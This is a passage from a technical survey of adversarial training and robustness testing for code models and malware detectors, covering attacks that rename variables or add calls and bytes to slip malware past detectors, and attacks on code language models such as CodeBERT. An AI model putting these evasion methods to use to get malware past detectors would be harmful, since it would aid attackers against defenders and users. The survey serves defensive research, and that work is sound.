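| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reads tokens | 92.9% | 94.0% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| ASTNN, reads syntax trees | 98.2% | 98.1% | 92.1% | 54.7% |

This large improvement came from examples that made up only 5% of the training data, but the attack still succeeded about half the time. Adding more examples tended to make the models more robust but, beyond a certain number, less accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether renewing the examples during training would work better, as it did for Ivgi and Berant.

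### The order of edits

None of these five studies searches over the order of edits during training. They differ in what else they search:

| Study | Place of the edit | Name or other content | New adversarial examples during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Random | Gradient | Every one or two passes |
| Yefet and colleagues | One variable, or the end of the method | Gradient | Yes |
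| Srikant and colleagues | Gradient | Gradient | Yes |
| Bielik and Vechev | Random samples | Random samples | Every pass |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random proposals, accepted or rejected | Random proposals, accepted or rejected | No |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm covers the order of edits when k is greater than 1, because it enumerates whole sequences. With k = 1 there is no order to choose, so any robustness to combinations must carry over from single edits. Their result with five edits suggests that much of this robustness carries over, though the ten sampled sequences would usually miss a rare damaging combination.

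Quiring and colleagues' Monte Carlo tree search chooses both the edits and their order. But Wang and colleagues needed more than 20 days to train an authorship model against it, which helps explain why the other studies use only single edits or unordered sets of edits.

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) attack models by applying behaviour-preserving transformations to the program itself, so every adversarial example is a real program rather than a point in embedding space. They also provide a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against such attacks and derive a simple training method from it. They report that this method improved the robustness of every model they tested by more than competing defences did, against both existing attacks and their own.

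### Code language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on large language models for code tends to use data augmentation, which needs no inner maximisation. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the main emerging defence as "adversarial training through data augmentation". Developers automatically disguise malicious code with behaviour-preserving changes and add the disguised code to the training data so that the model learns to recognise it. The survey warns that poorly chosen transformations can make a model worse on ordinary code or vulnerable to new attacks, and it calls for tools that produce varied transformations and can prove them correct.

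*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tunes models on perturbed data. Its adversary alters the prompt to make the model write faulty or insecure code. The adversary sees only the model's outputs and can't send millions of queries, so it can use neither gradients nor exhaustive search. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of such prompts is data augmentation rather than adversarial training, no matter how much the prompts degraded the original model's code.

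*SemRep* (2026) trains a model directly on behaviour-preserving transformations. The model may then reason that an altered program is equivalent to a familiar one, or rewrite it in a more familiar form before working on it. Neither approach requires finding the version of the program with the highest loss. The robustness test uses fixed types of change to comments, syntax and formatting.

Two other studies search for hard examples before they fine-tune. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) studies a detector of code written by language models. An attack called MIST makes small changes to code that fool the detector, which is then trained on the changed code. Examples from MIST improved robustness more than examples from other attacks. This agrees with Srikant and colleagues' finding that a better search produces more useful training examples,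 although here the examples are prepared before fine-tuning.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) studies models that find code to match a written query. The adversary changes a snippet so that it seems to fit a query better than it should. The defence fine-tunes CodeT5+ to match each query with its correct snippet and reject the altered ones. A second version mixes in ordinary training data to preserve search quality. The robustness test uses two static attacks, one prepared against the original CodeT5+ and the other against another model, OASIS. Since neither attack adapts to the fine-tuned model, the test can't show whether a new search for attacks would find new weaknesses.

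*Code-A1* (2026) trains two language models that keep adapting to each other. One writes code and is rewarded for passing tests. The other, the adversary, reads that code and is rewarded for writing tests that expose its defects, rather than for editing programs. As the first model improves, the second has to find harder tests, much as an inner maximisation has to find new edits when the parameters change. The second model learns across many programs, whereas the searches over edits start afresh on each one. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder models, the first model wrote code at least as well as models trained on tests written by people. This result shows a gain in writing correct code but doesn't measure robustness to behaviour-preserving edits.

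## Training experiments on malware detectors

People who write malware want a detector to classify it as harmless, while nobody gains from having a harmless program flagged. Adversarial training for a detector can therefore search for the worst version of each malicious file and leave the harmless files as they are. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, trained detectors of Windows malware with this objective:

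min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, malicious) ] + E[ L(θ, x, harmless) ]

The first average runs over malicious files and the second over harmless ones.

Their detector takes a binary feature vector with 22,761 entries, one for each Windows function that at least one program in their data calls. The adversary may only add calls, so S(x) contains every vector that has a 1 wherever x does. If vectors had only three entries, S(x) for x = (1, 0, 0) would contain four vectors: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

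The order in which the adversary adds calls does not affect the vector, so the k-adversary can search over sets of added calls instead of ordered sequences. There are still far too many sets to try, since a program that calls 100 of the functions has 2²²⁶⁶¹ allowed versions, a number with more than 6,800 digits.

### Gradient steps and rounding

Al-Dujaili and colleagues let each entry take any value from 0 to 1 during the search. They take 50 gradient steps of size 0.02, just enough to move an entry from 0 to 1 if its slope stays positive. They then round every entry to 0 or 1, restore any 1 that the original vector had, and keep the new vector only if its loss is higher than the original's.

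The experiments used two ways of rounding. Suppose the gradient steps turn (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0.7, 0.4). Deterministic rounding with a threshold of 0.5 always gives (1, 1, 0). Randomised rounding draws a separate threshold for each entry, so the second entry becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and the third with probability 0.4. It gives (1, 1, 0) 42% of the time, (1, 1, 1) 28%, (1, 0, 0) 18% and (1, 0, 1) 12%. Randomised rounding can therefore produce different training examples from the same file on different passes.

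Two other searches move only between binary vectors. One repeatedly sets every entry whose slope is at least the root mean square of all the slopes, and keeps the visited vector with the highest loss. The other changes a single entry per step.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless files, 60% of them for training. Their detector was a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. For comparison, they also trained a network with an earlier method by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's output for "harmless" instead of its loss. The table shows how often malware in the test set evaded each network under each attack.

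| Search used in training | Attack: deterministic rounding | Attack: randomised rounding | Attack: many entries per step | Attack: one entry per step | Attack: Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Many entries per step | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
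| One entry per step | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Testing with the training attack alone would have been misleading. When the network was trained with deterministic rounding, 6.4% of malware evaded it using the training attack, but 99.2% did using the method of Grosse and colleagues. With randomised rounding, the rates were 5.9% and 35.0%. The network trained with randomised rounding misses 5.7% of unaltered malware, so four of the five attacks barely raised its evasion rate.

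The search that changes one entry per step was the weakest attack and the least useful for adversarial training. Its definition suggests why. If the most promising change is to remove a call that the malware already makes, the add-only rule restores the call and the next step tries the same change again, so the search can stay where it started.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the success of randomised rounding to the variety of vectors it produces. They estimate that it gave the network about four distinct vectors per malicious file over the whole of training, compared with 2.6 for deterministic rounding. Training with the method of Grosse and colleagues produced even fewer, 1.6 per file, yet its highest evasion rate was 69.3%, against 99.2% for deterministic rounding. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) varies the models instead, using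 an ensemble of networks that each train adversarially on a random subset of the features.

Randomised rounding also raised the share of harmless files that the network flagged, from 8.2% to 11.8%. Either rate would be far too high for an antivirus product.

Later work still replaces the discrete search with a continuous one. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) seeks the fewest feature changes that get malware past a detector. It describes this problem as intractable and optimises a smooth substitute instead.

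### A learned search over sandbox reports

The add-only set includes every combination of added calls. Al-Dujaili and colleagues didn't build programs to match their vectors, so some of the vectors may belong to no working program. AutoRobust, which Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues developed in *How to Train your Antivirus*, avoids this by building each adversarial example from permitted changes, one at a time. They treat the search as a sequential decision problem and solve it with reinforcement learning.

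In this problem, the state is the current version of a sandbox report, which lists the files, registry keys, commands and system functions that a program used. An action adds or replaces an entry in the report. There are 156 possible actions, each combining one of three kinds of change, one of 13 report sections and one of four sources for the new text. The agent receives a reward when the detector becomes less confident in the correct label. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training raises the probability of actions that tend to be followed by high rewards.

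Rewards that arrive several steps later also count, so an agent can learn to make a change that gains nothing until another follows. The loop conversion that greedy search rejected in the earlier example, which used invented losses, is such a change. Training an agent this way brings back the ordered sequence of changes that the feature vectors had removed.

AutoRobust could handle edits that enable or block one another, but its experiments on sandbox reports don't show how well. The entries in each section of a report have no order, and the search avoids overwriting entries it has already replaced. The result therefore depends mainly on which changes the agent makes, and much less on their order.

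An industrial partner supplied the detector, which it uses as a component of a well-known commercial antivirus. The detector takes the whole report on a program as input, without features chosen by experts. The data were reports on 26,200 Windows programs, 8,600 of them harmless and 17,600 malicious. The malware came from only three families, chosen because they behave maliciously without a network connection.

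Each of the 15 training rounds starts with a new agent, which attacks the current detector. The detector then trains for one pass on a mixture of original and altered reports. For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained another new agent and used reports that neither the agent nor the detector had seen. Agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, so testing with an old agent would have made the detector look more robust than it was.

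One version of the detector separates malware from harmless programs, and a multiclass version also distinguishes between malware families. The adversary could make 1,000 or 2,000 changes to a report, which has about 1,000 entries on average. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Detector | Changes allowed | No adversarial training | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
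| Malicious or harmless | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Malicious or harmless | 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Multiclass | 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Multiclass | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The fall from about 100% to about 0% is for the multiclass detector. For the two-label detector, which performs the main task of an antivirus, the figure started at 74% to 80%. Accuracy on unaltered reports did not fall for either detector, and it rose slightly for the two-label one, from 99.0% to 99.1%.

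These are the best results of any training experiment on malware described here, but they come from one type of model and three malware families. The agent also edited reports instead of running altered programs, which kept training to hours rather than years.

### A guarantee that needs the best possible attacker

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it gets a report past the detector within a fixed number of changes, and 0 if it fails. According to a theorem in AutoRobust, the detector is robust with probability p exactly when the agent's best possible policy has an expected reward of 1 − p. For example, if the best policy succeeds on 3 reports out of 200, its expected reward is 0.015 and p is 0.985.

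This is true almost by definition, since the expected reward is the attack's success rate. The difficulty is finding the best policy. A trained agent may be worse than the best one, so its success rate gives only an upper limit on p. The agent in the final test succeeded on no reports, so the limit was 1, which rules out no value of p.

The proof relies on the policy gradient theorem to find the best policy. The theorem gives the direction in which to adjust a policy to raise its expected reward, but repeated adjustments can end at a policy that is only locally best. The best policy would find a successful sequence of changes whenever one existed, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

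The agents in the experiments also differ from the one in the theorem. They earn rewards for lowering the detector's confidence, and in some runs they lose reward for every step, so the policy that earns the most reward may not succeed most often. They also receive the report only as 32 numbers from the detector's last hidden layer, and the same change may have different effects on two reports with similar numbers.

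The 0% result is therefore strong evidence that this kind of agent fails against this detector. It isn't a certificate of robustness, although Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say their method guarantees a probabilistic level of robustness.

### Detectors that read raw bytes

Some detectors read the raw bytes of a program file rather than a list of features or a sandbox report. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained one called MalConv, which reads up to two megabytes of a file. Half of each training batch was altered files and half was originals, so the objective weighted the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss equally.

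The experiments used three attacks from earlier research, all meant to preserve the program's behaviour. One rewrites instructions in place, one moves code within the file, and one adds bytes that never run. The first two try many transformations and keep those that change the model's input in roughly the direction that raises the loss.

Computing time had previously ruled out such training. The attack that rewrites instructions took 4,424 seconds per file on average. One pass through the training data needs 55,000 batches with four altered files each, so it would have taken about 31 years of computation. Lucas and colleagues limited each attack to one to ten passes over a file instead of 200, removed slow steps from the code, and ran more than 140 attacks at once on 13 servers. One pass through the data then took one to ten days.

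Cutting the search short cost surprisingly little. This table shows how often the code-moving attack, with up to 200 passes per file, succeeded against networks trained on shorter versions of it:

| Passes per file in training | Seconds per training example | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 | 30% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% |

The choice of changes mattered more than the length of the search. Training on randomly moved code reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while five passes of the guided search reduced it to 13%. For added bytes, random choices reduced it from 84% to 79% and guided ones to 30%. Random rewriting of instructions had no effect. The guided versions of the first two attacks took only 12% to 20% longer, so there was little reason to use random changes. Comparing random with guided changes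 isolates the inner maximisation, and the difference is clearer here than in most of the experiments on source code.

In the best cases, training cut attack success from 90% to 5% for moved code, from 26% to 6% for rewritten instructions and from 84% to 30% for added bytes. Each result comes from a network trained on that attack. A single network trained on all three attacks did nearly as well, with attack success rates of 14%, 13% and 21%, respectively. Lucas and colleagues used 100 malicious files in the tests and repeated each attack five times.

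Adversarial training somewhat reduced detection of unaltered malware. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, the original network caught 96.1% of unaltered malware, while the network trained on all three attacks caught 91.2%. When training used larger amounts of added bytes, detection fell to 17% and the attack succeeded more often than before. Most of the robustness appeared within the first 10,000 batches, but detection of unaltered malware was then at its lowest and took the rest of the pass to recover.

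The attacks work only on uncompressed, unencrypted 32-bit Windows programs that a standard tool can translate back into instructions, so the results are not direct evidence about other files.

Testing robustness also takes a lot of computation, because every new detector needs a new set of attacks. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) found substitute measures that identify the most robust detector in a group using about 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

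### Training on changes that no program could show

Changing a feature vector takes far less time than changing a program and checking that it still works. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in its malware experiments, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack on real files took 45 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether a detector trained on unrealistic changes resists realistic ones.

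If the allowed set contains the vector of every program the adversary could produce, and the detector classifies every member correctly, then no real program can fool it, even though most of the vectors belong to no program. Dong and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they trained on the convex hull of synonyms. The argument fails if the set leaves out some real programs, or if the detector cannot classify the whole set correctly.

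Pierazzi and colleagues give reasons to expect the first failure. Altered malware need not resemble the original file, so a limit on the size of the perturbation has little relevance to real attacks. Using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, they produced working malicious apps that evaded both the detector DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN hardened in feature space. They call for defences in the problem space. However, Sec-SVM spreads its weights over many features and doesn't train on adversarial examples, so its failure doesn't show whether adversarial training would work.

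Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks, and the results differed by field. It did protect detectors of botnet traffic (network traffic from hijacked computers). None of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of real traffic, such as the dependence of total bytes on the number of packets. Yet training on them raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three data sets to 100% on all of them. Training on realistic examples also raised accuracy to 100%, but it lowered performance on unaltered traffic more.

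For Windows malware, training on unrealistic alterations barely improved detection of the realistic attack. The next table gives the accuracy of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on files altered by that attack. Each retrained model learned from altered copies of 1,500 malicious files.

| Examples used in retraining | Accuracy under the realistic attack |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
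| PGD | 76.83% |
| Genetic search without feature rules | 75.35% |
| Genetic search with feature rules | 75.75% |
| Realistic attack | 95.24% |

Training on 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. Making the examples obey the known rules about features didn't help either, so impossible feature vectors weren't the only problem.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing how the attacks move an example. In the botnet data, PGD and the realistic attack moved examples in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine between 0.88 and 0.97, and both changed the same feature most. In the malware data, the cosine was 0.39. PGD moved a malicious file by an average of 2% of the distance to the nearest harmless one, while the realistic attack moved it by 42 times that distance.

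These distances suggest that the unrealistic allowed set was too small and left out the real attacks, so the malware experiment doesn't refute the argument for training on a larger set. The experiment is also limited because its PGD examples came from a separate neural network, as a random forest has no gradients. In addition, the forest was retrained only once, rather than repeatedly on new attacks as it changed. The realistic training also had an advantage because it used the same attack as the test.

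AutoRobust's comparison is consistent with the malware result, since gradient-based training barely reduced the attack's success. Lucas and colleagues found a partial benefit. They trained MalConv on files in which a search had overwritten the most influential bytes, regardless of whether the program still ran. This reduced the success of their three realistic attacks by 16 to 36 percentage points, but detection of unaltered malware fell from 96% to 86%, a larger drop than training on any of the realistic attacks caused at the settings they recommend.

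*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that keep adapting as malware changes. Adversarial training on the original data was essential against PGD attacks in feature space. It brought only marginal gains against an attack on the program files, and it severely reduced detection of unaltered malware. The paper concludes that training designed for attacks on images does not carry over to malware. But the undefended detector already resisted the attack on files surprisingly well, which left less for training to improve.

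On this evidence, unrealistic examples are useful when they shift the detector's input in the same direction as real changes do, and about as far. To check this, a defender must produce some realistic examples, though perhaps fewer than full training would need.

### Greedy and learned searches compared in 2026

AutoRobust differs from gradient-based training in both the changes it allows and the way it searches for them, so its results can't show how much the learned search contributes. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, separated the two. They trained seven Android malware detectors against a greedy search and against a learned policy, with the same list of permitted additions to an app. After 15 rounds, the average success rates of the two attacks were:

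| Search used in training | Learned attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |

McFadden and colleagues explain that the greedy search keeps returning to a small part of the list, while a policy that is still learning tries many different combinations. Al-Dujaili and colleagues give a similar reason for the success of randomised rounding.

Training with the learned search clearly gives better protection against the learned attack. Its advantage against the greedy attack comes almost entirely from two linear detectors, on which greedy training failed. On the other five detectors, the greedy attack succeeded 19% of the time after learned training and 20% after greedy training. Learned training reduced performance on unaltered apps more than greedy training did. The average F1 score in the first month of testing was 80.4 without adversarial training,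 77.3 with the greedy search and 74.8 with the learned one.

Training gave the detectors little protection against additions left out of it. When McFadden and colleagues trained with half of the list, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using that half and 91.3% of the time using the full list.

Updating a detector can also undo its adversarial training. Malware changes over time, so McFadden and colleagues retrained the hardened detectors every month on 400 new apps. Over three years, an attack policy fixed at the start had an average success rate of 0.1% against detectors that were not updated and 19.4% against those that were. Adding adversarial examples to the updates reduced the rate to 0.6%, and the detectors kept up with new malware about as well as those updated only on new apps. A new policy trained against each updated detector would probably succeed more often.

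## Tests with stronger searches and unseen edits

The accuracies and success rates in the training experiments all come from particular attacks. An attack is an attempt at the inner maximisation, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst loss:

highest loss the attack finds ≤ highest loss in the allowed set

Accuracy measured under an attack is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy. When an attack fails on a program, the test can't show whether the program has no damaging version or the search missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

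### One model, four search budgets

Suppose a model classifies 100 programs correctly, and the adversary may apply any of the 64 sequences of two edits. The programs differ in how many of these sequences cause an error:

| Programs | Damaging sequences out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 32 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

The true robust accuracy is 40%. A tester who tries randomly chosen sequences, without repeats, should expect these results:

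| Sequences tried per program | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 32 | 46% |
| 64 | 40% |

Every row uses the same model. Even after the search has tried half of all sequences, the measured accuracy is six points too high, mostly because of the ten programs with only one damaging sequence.

Combining attacks also lowers the estimate. If two attacks each fool 30 of the 100 programs, with 10 in common, each alone gives an accuracy of 70%. Counting a program as robust only if it withstands both gives 50%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this scoring method, which uses the best attack for each input instead of the best attack on average.

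These tests assume the attack stays inside the allowed set. If a faulty edit changes what a program does, the model's new answer may be correct, so the test can make the model look less robust than it is.

### Gradient masking

A gradient search can fail because the model has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR. Each had been described as robust against an adversary with full access to the model, but without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, in which the gradient is missing, random, or too small or too large to use, so standard searches could not find the adversarial examples that still existed. With searches adapted to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the claims about them held up.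 The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, is the closest to the case of programs because it makes the input discrete. It replaces each pixel value with a row of 1s and 0s. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers trained a network against a search over these discrete values and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same search. A search that used a smooth approximation of the encoding reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The weaker search had missed the network's errors during the test and supplied poor examples during training.

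There had been a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of gradient masking. The others are:

- A single gradient step does better than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
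- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Some inputs survive even when the adversary may change them without limit.

These signs can reveal a poor search, but a search that shows none of them may still be poor. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases.

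Some of the signs also apply to programs. Random edits should not beat a guided search with the same budget, and an adversary allowed up to five edits should succeed at least as often as an adversary allowed only one.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects guidelines for such tests and notes that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

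The tests were still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though almost all had undergone some adaptive testing. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers.

They found several reasons for the earlier failures. Some researchers had reused an attack that beat a previous defence without considering what the new one required. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor guide to errors, so even a perfect search could have failed. Robey and colleagues make the same objection to the cross-entropy. Many researchers claimed that adding adversarial training made their defence even stronger, but several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack used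 in training was too weak.

Image researchers also adopted AutoAttack as a common test, and it was still the usual one in 2025 and 2026, for example in Wu and colleagues' experiments and Bunzel's survey. A common test makes results comparable and stops researchers from choosing a weak attack for their own defence. It doesn't replace adaptive testing, since Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can fit an attack to every new defence. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that still show an advantage under adaptive attacks.

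### Five attacks on the same code models

Tests of code models have no equally accepted standard, and the choice of attack can change the result completely. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, ran five attacks on the same models. None of the attacks uses gradients. One of the targets was CodeBERT, a language model for code, which they had trained to detect security vulnerabilities in Java programs. It classified 98.7% of the unedited test programs correctly. The attacks started from those programs:

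| Attack | Changes it makes | Success rate | Average queries to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random new names, over many rounds | 57.1% | 1,877 |
| ACCENT | New names with similar embeddings | 31.1% | 236 |
| StyleTransfer | Random structural edits | 22.0% | 397 |
| WIR-Random | Random new names, one pass | 18.2% | 276 |
| ALERT | New names that suit the context | 4.2% | 2,719 |

MHM is the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier that Zhang and colleagues used for retraining. Testing with ALERT alone would suggest that about 96% of the correct predictions are robust, while testing with MHM alone would suggest 43%. The true figure is below 43% if any other attack succeeds on a program where MHM fails.

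Du and colleagues conclude that attacks with more queries generally succeed more often. MHM and WIR-Random, which both choose names at random, fit this pattern, but ALERT made the most queries and succeeded least, probably because it allows only names that look natural. A low success rate can therefore come from a short search or a small set of allowed names, and only the short search is a fault in the test.

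The choice of attack reverses the robustness ranking of three vulnerability detectors. Under MHM, CodeBERT was the least robust, with an attack success rate of 57.1%, and PLBART was the most robust, at 25.1%. Under ALERT, CodeBERT was the most robust, at 4.2%, and PLBART the least, at 17.3%.

Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers that test code models with behaviour-preserving edits. They likewise stress that the method of choosing edits matters as much as the list of edits.

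### Training on one edit and testing on another

Researchers can test a trained model with a stronger search over the same list of edits, or with edits that training left out. Earlier studies often varied the search but kept the type of edit, for example by training on one method of renaming and testing on another.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested transfer between types of edit. They used six vulnerability detectors, all language models trained on code, and two collections of C and C++ functions, CodeXGLUE and VulDeePecker. Their 11 edits include renaming or reordering a function's parameters, inserting code that never runs, moving the function's body into a separate function, adding or removing comments, and applying one of the other ten edits at random.

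The experiment applied each edit in turn to every test program and compared training on unedited programs, on programs with the same edit, and on programs with a different edit. The table gives the average change in points relative to ordinary training and testing.

| Training programs | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same edit as in the test | −0.7 | −0.8 |
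| Different edit from the test | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the tested edit recovered about two thirds of the loss, 69.0% on one data set and 66.2% on the other. Training on a different edit increased the loss by 30.2% and 77.5%. The 77.5% is higher than a rise from 4.3 to 5.9 points would give because it seems to average the detectors' separate percentages, which gives great weight to detectors that had lost very little. On CodeXGLUE the loss grew for all six detectors, but on VulDeePecker it shrank slightly for two.

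The design is also harsher than most adversarial training, because Risse and Böhme applied the chosen edit to every training program, leaving no originals. They did not search for the most damaging edit. A detector trained only on programs with an extra comment, for example, may come to depend on that comment. Their result shows that robustness to one edit need not carry over to others, but it doesn't show that training on a varied mixture would fail. Accuracy partly recovered when they trained on a random mixture of the other nine edits, though some of that recovery may come from near-duplicates, since several edits in the list add comments.

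This differs from the transfer Ramakrishnan and colleagues found, where training on single edits helped against sequences of five edits from the same list. The closest parallel is in malware detection, where McFadden and colleagues' detectors resisted the additions used in training but failed once the attack could use the full list.

Risse and Böhme also tested changes that should alter the prediction. They paired 13,100 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The detectors' average accuracy fell from 65.7% on the standard test to 43.4% on the pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. A detector that gave the same answer for every program would be perfectly robust to every edit, so a robustness score means little unless the detector also changes its answer when it should. Uncertain labels also limit these figures. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and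 could confirm a vulnerability in only 68.

### Fixed edits in 2025

Many tests of code models apply each edit in a predetermined way and average the results. The average measures how sensitive a model is to a typical edit, not how well it performs in the worst case.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, used four structural edits: reversing a condition and swapping its branches, splitting a compound condition, converting a loop, and flipping a comparison such as `a < b`. When an edit could be applied in several places in a function, they made a separate version for each, so 23,144 functions produced 48,182 edited ones. Splitting conditions lowered the models' performance by 1.3% on average, and reversing conditions lowered it by 15.8%.

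UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average over the four edits. Li and colleagues attribute this to its pre-training, which trained it to give similar representations to altered versions of the same input. But in Risse and Böhme's test on CodeXGLUE, UniXcoder lost 4.3 points, the most of the six detectors, and inserting a comment hurt it much more than the others. The two studies used different training data, so the edits may not explain the whole difference, but a model that is barely affected by some edits may still be strongly affected by another.

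Averages also hide failures on individual programs. If an edit turns 6% of predictions from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point. Robust accuracy counts a program only if the model is right on the original and on every edited version, so it would fall by at least six points. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examines whether combining a detector's predictions on edited versions, for example by majority vote, could improve its performance. A majority vote can be right even when the detector is wrong on some versions, and an adversary needs only one of those.

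Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested models that identify a program's author. They took 4,072 solutions from LeetCode, a website that sets programming exercises and checks the answers automatically. They asked the language model GPT-4o to apply each of 28 edits to every solution, which gave 114,016 edited programs. LeetCode accepted only 41.85% of them. Only 35,498, or 31% of the edited programs, also passed further checks that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other.

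The success rate of these single edits ranged from 15.7% to 56.6% across seven language models. The rates appear to count each edited program separately, so they are a poor measure of how many original programs have at least one version that fools the model. Each program had about nine valid versions. If each version fooled a model 18% of the time, independently of the others, 83% of the programs would have at least one that fools it. If the same programs failed under every edit, the share would be 18%. The actual share is probably between these two figures.

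Dipongkor and colleagues also ran ALERT on five of the models. It fooled them 72% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the fixed renaming edits. Not all of this gap is due to the search, because ALERT also uses the language model the target is based on and can choose entirely new names, while the fixed edits only change the naming style, such as from `total_sum` to `totalSum`. ALERT did very well here even though it was the worst attack against CodeBERT as a vulnerability detector, presumably because names reveal more about a program's author than about its security flaws.

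The smaller models resisted the fixed edits better than the larger ones. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models spreading their attention over many kinds of syntax, so that a single edit always leaves some clues intact. A sequence of edits could remove more of those clues, which might shrink the smaller models' advantage.

### Questions to ask about a robustness claim

These tests suggest five questions for anyone reading that a code model is robust:

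1. Which edits could the adversary use, and which of them were in the training data? Risse and Böhme's method of testing on an edit that training left out is a simple way to check for transfer.
2. How long were the edit sequences? The three studies with fixed edits apply one at a time, and Asgari and colleagues list combined edits and their interactions as a subject for future work.
3. How large was the search budget, and was accuracy still falling when it ran out? Athalye and colleagues argue against artificial limits on an attacker's computation, because a model that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust.
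4. Did the testers run a new search against the trained model, or did they reuse examples prepared for other models, as in *Vulnerable Code Search*?
5. Did the edited programs compile and behave as before? Asgari and colleagues ask researchers to report how many compile, but a loop that runs once too often also compiles, so the programs need to pass tests of their behaviour as well.

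## Methods that give guarantees or avoid the search

A certificate bounds the worst loss on one input from above, while an attack bounds it only from below:

highest loss an attack finds ≤ highest loss in the allowed set ≤ certified bound

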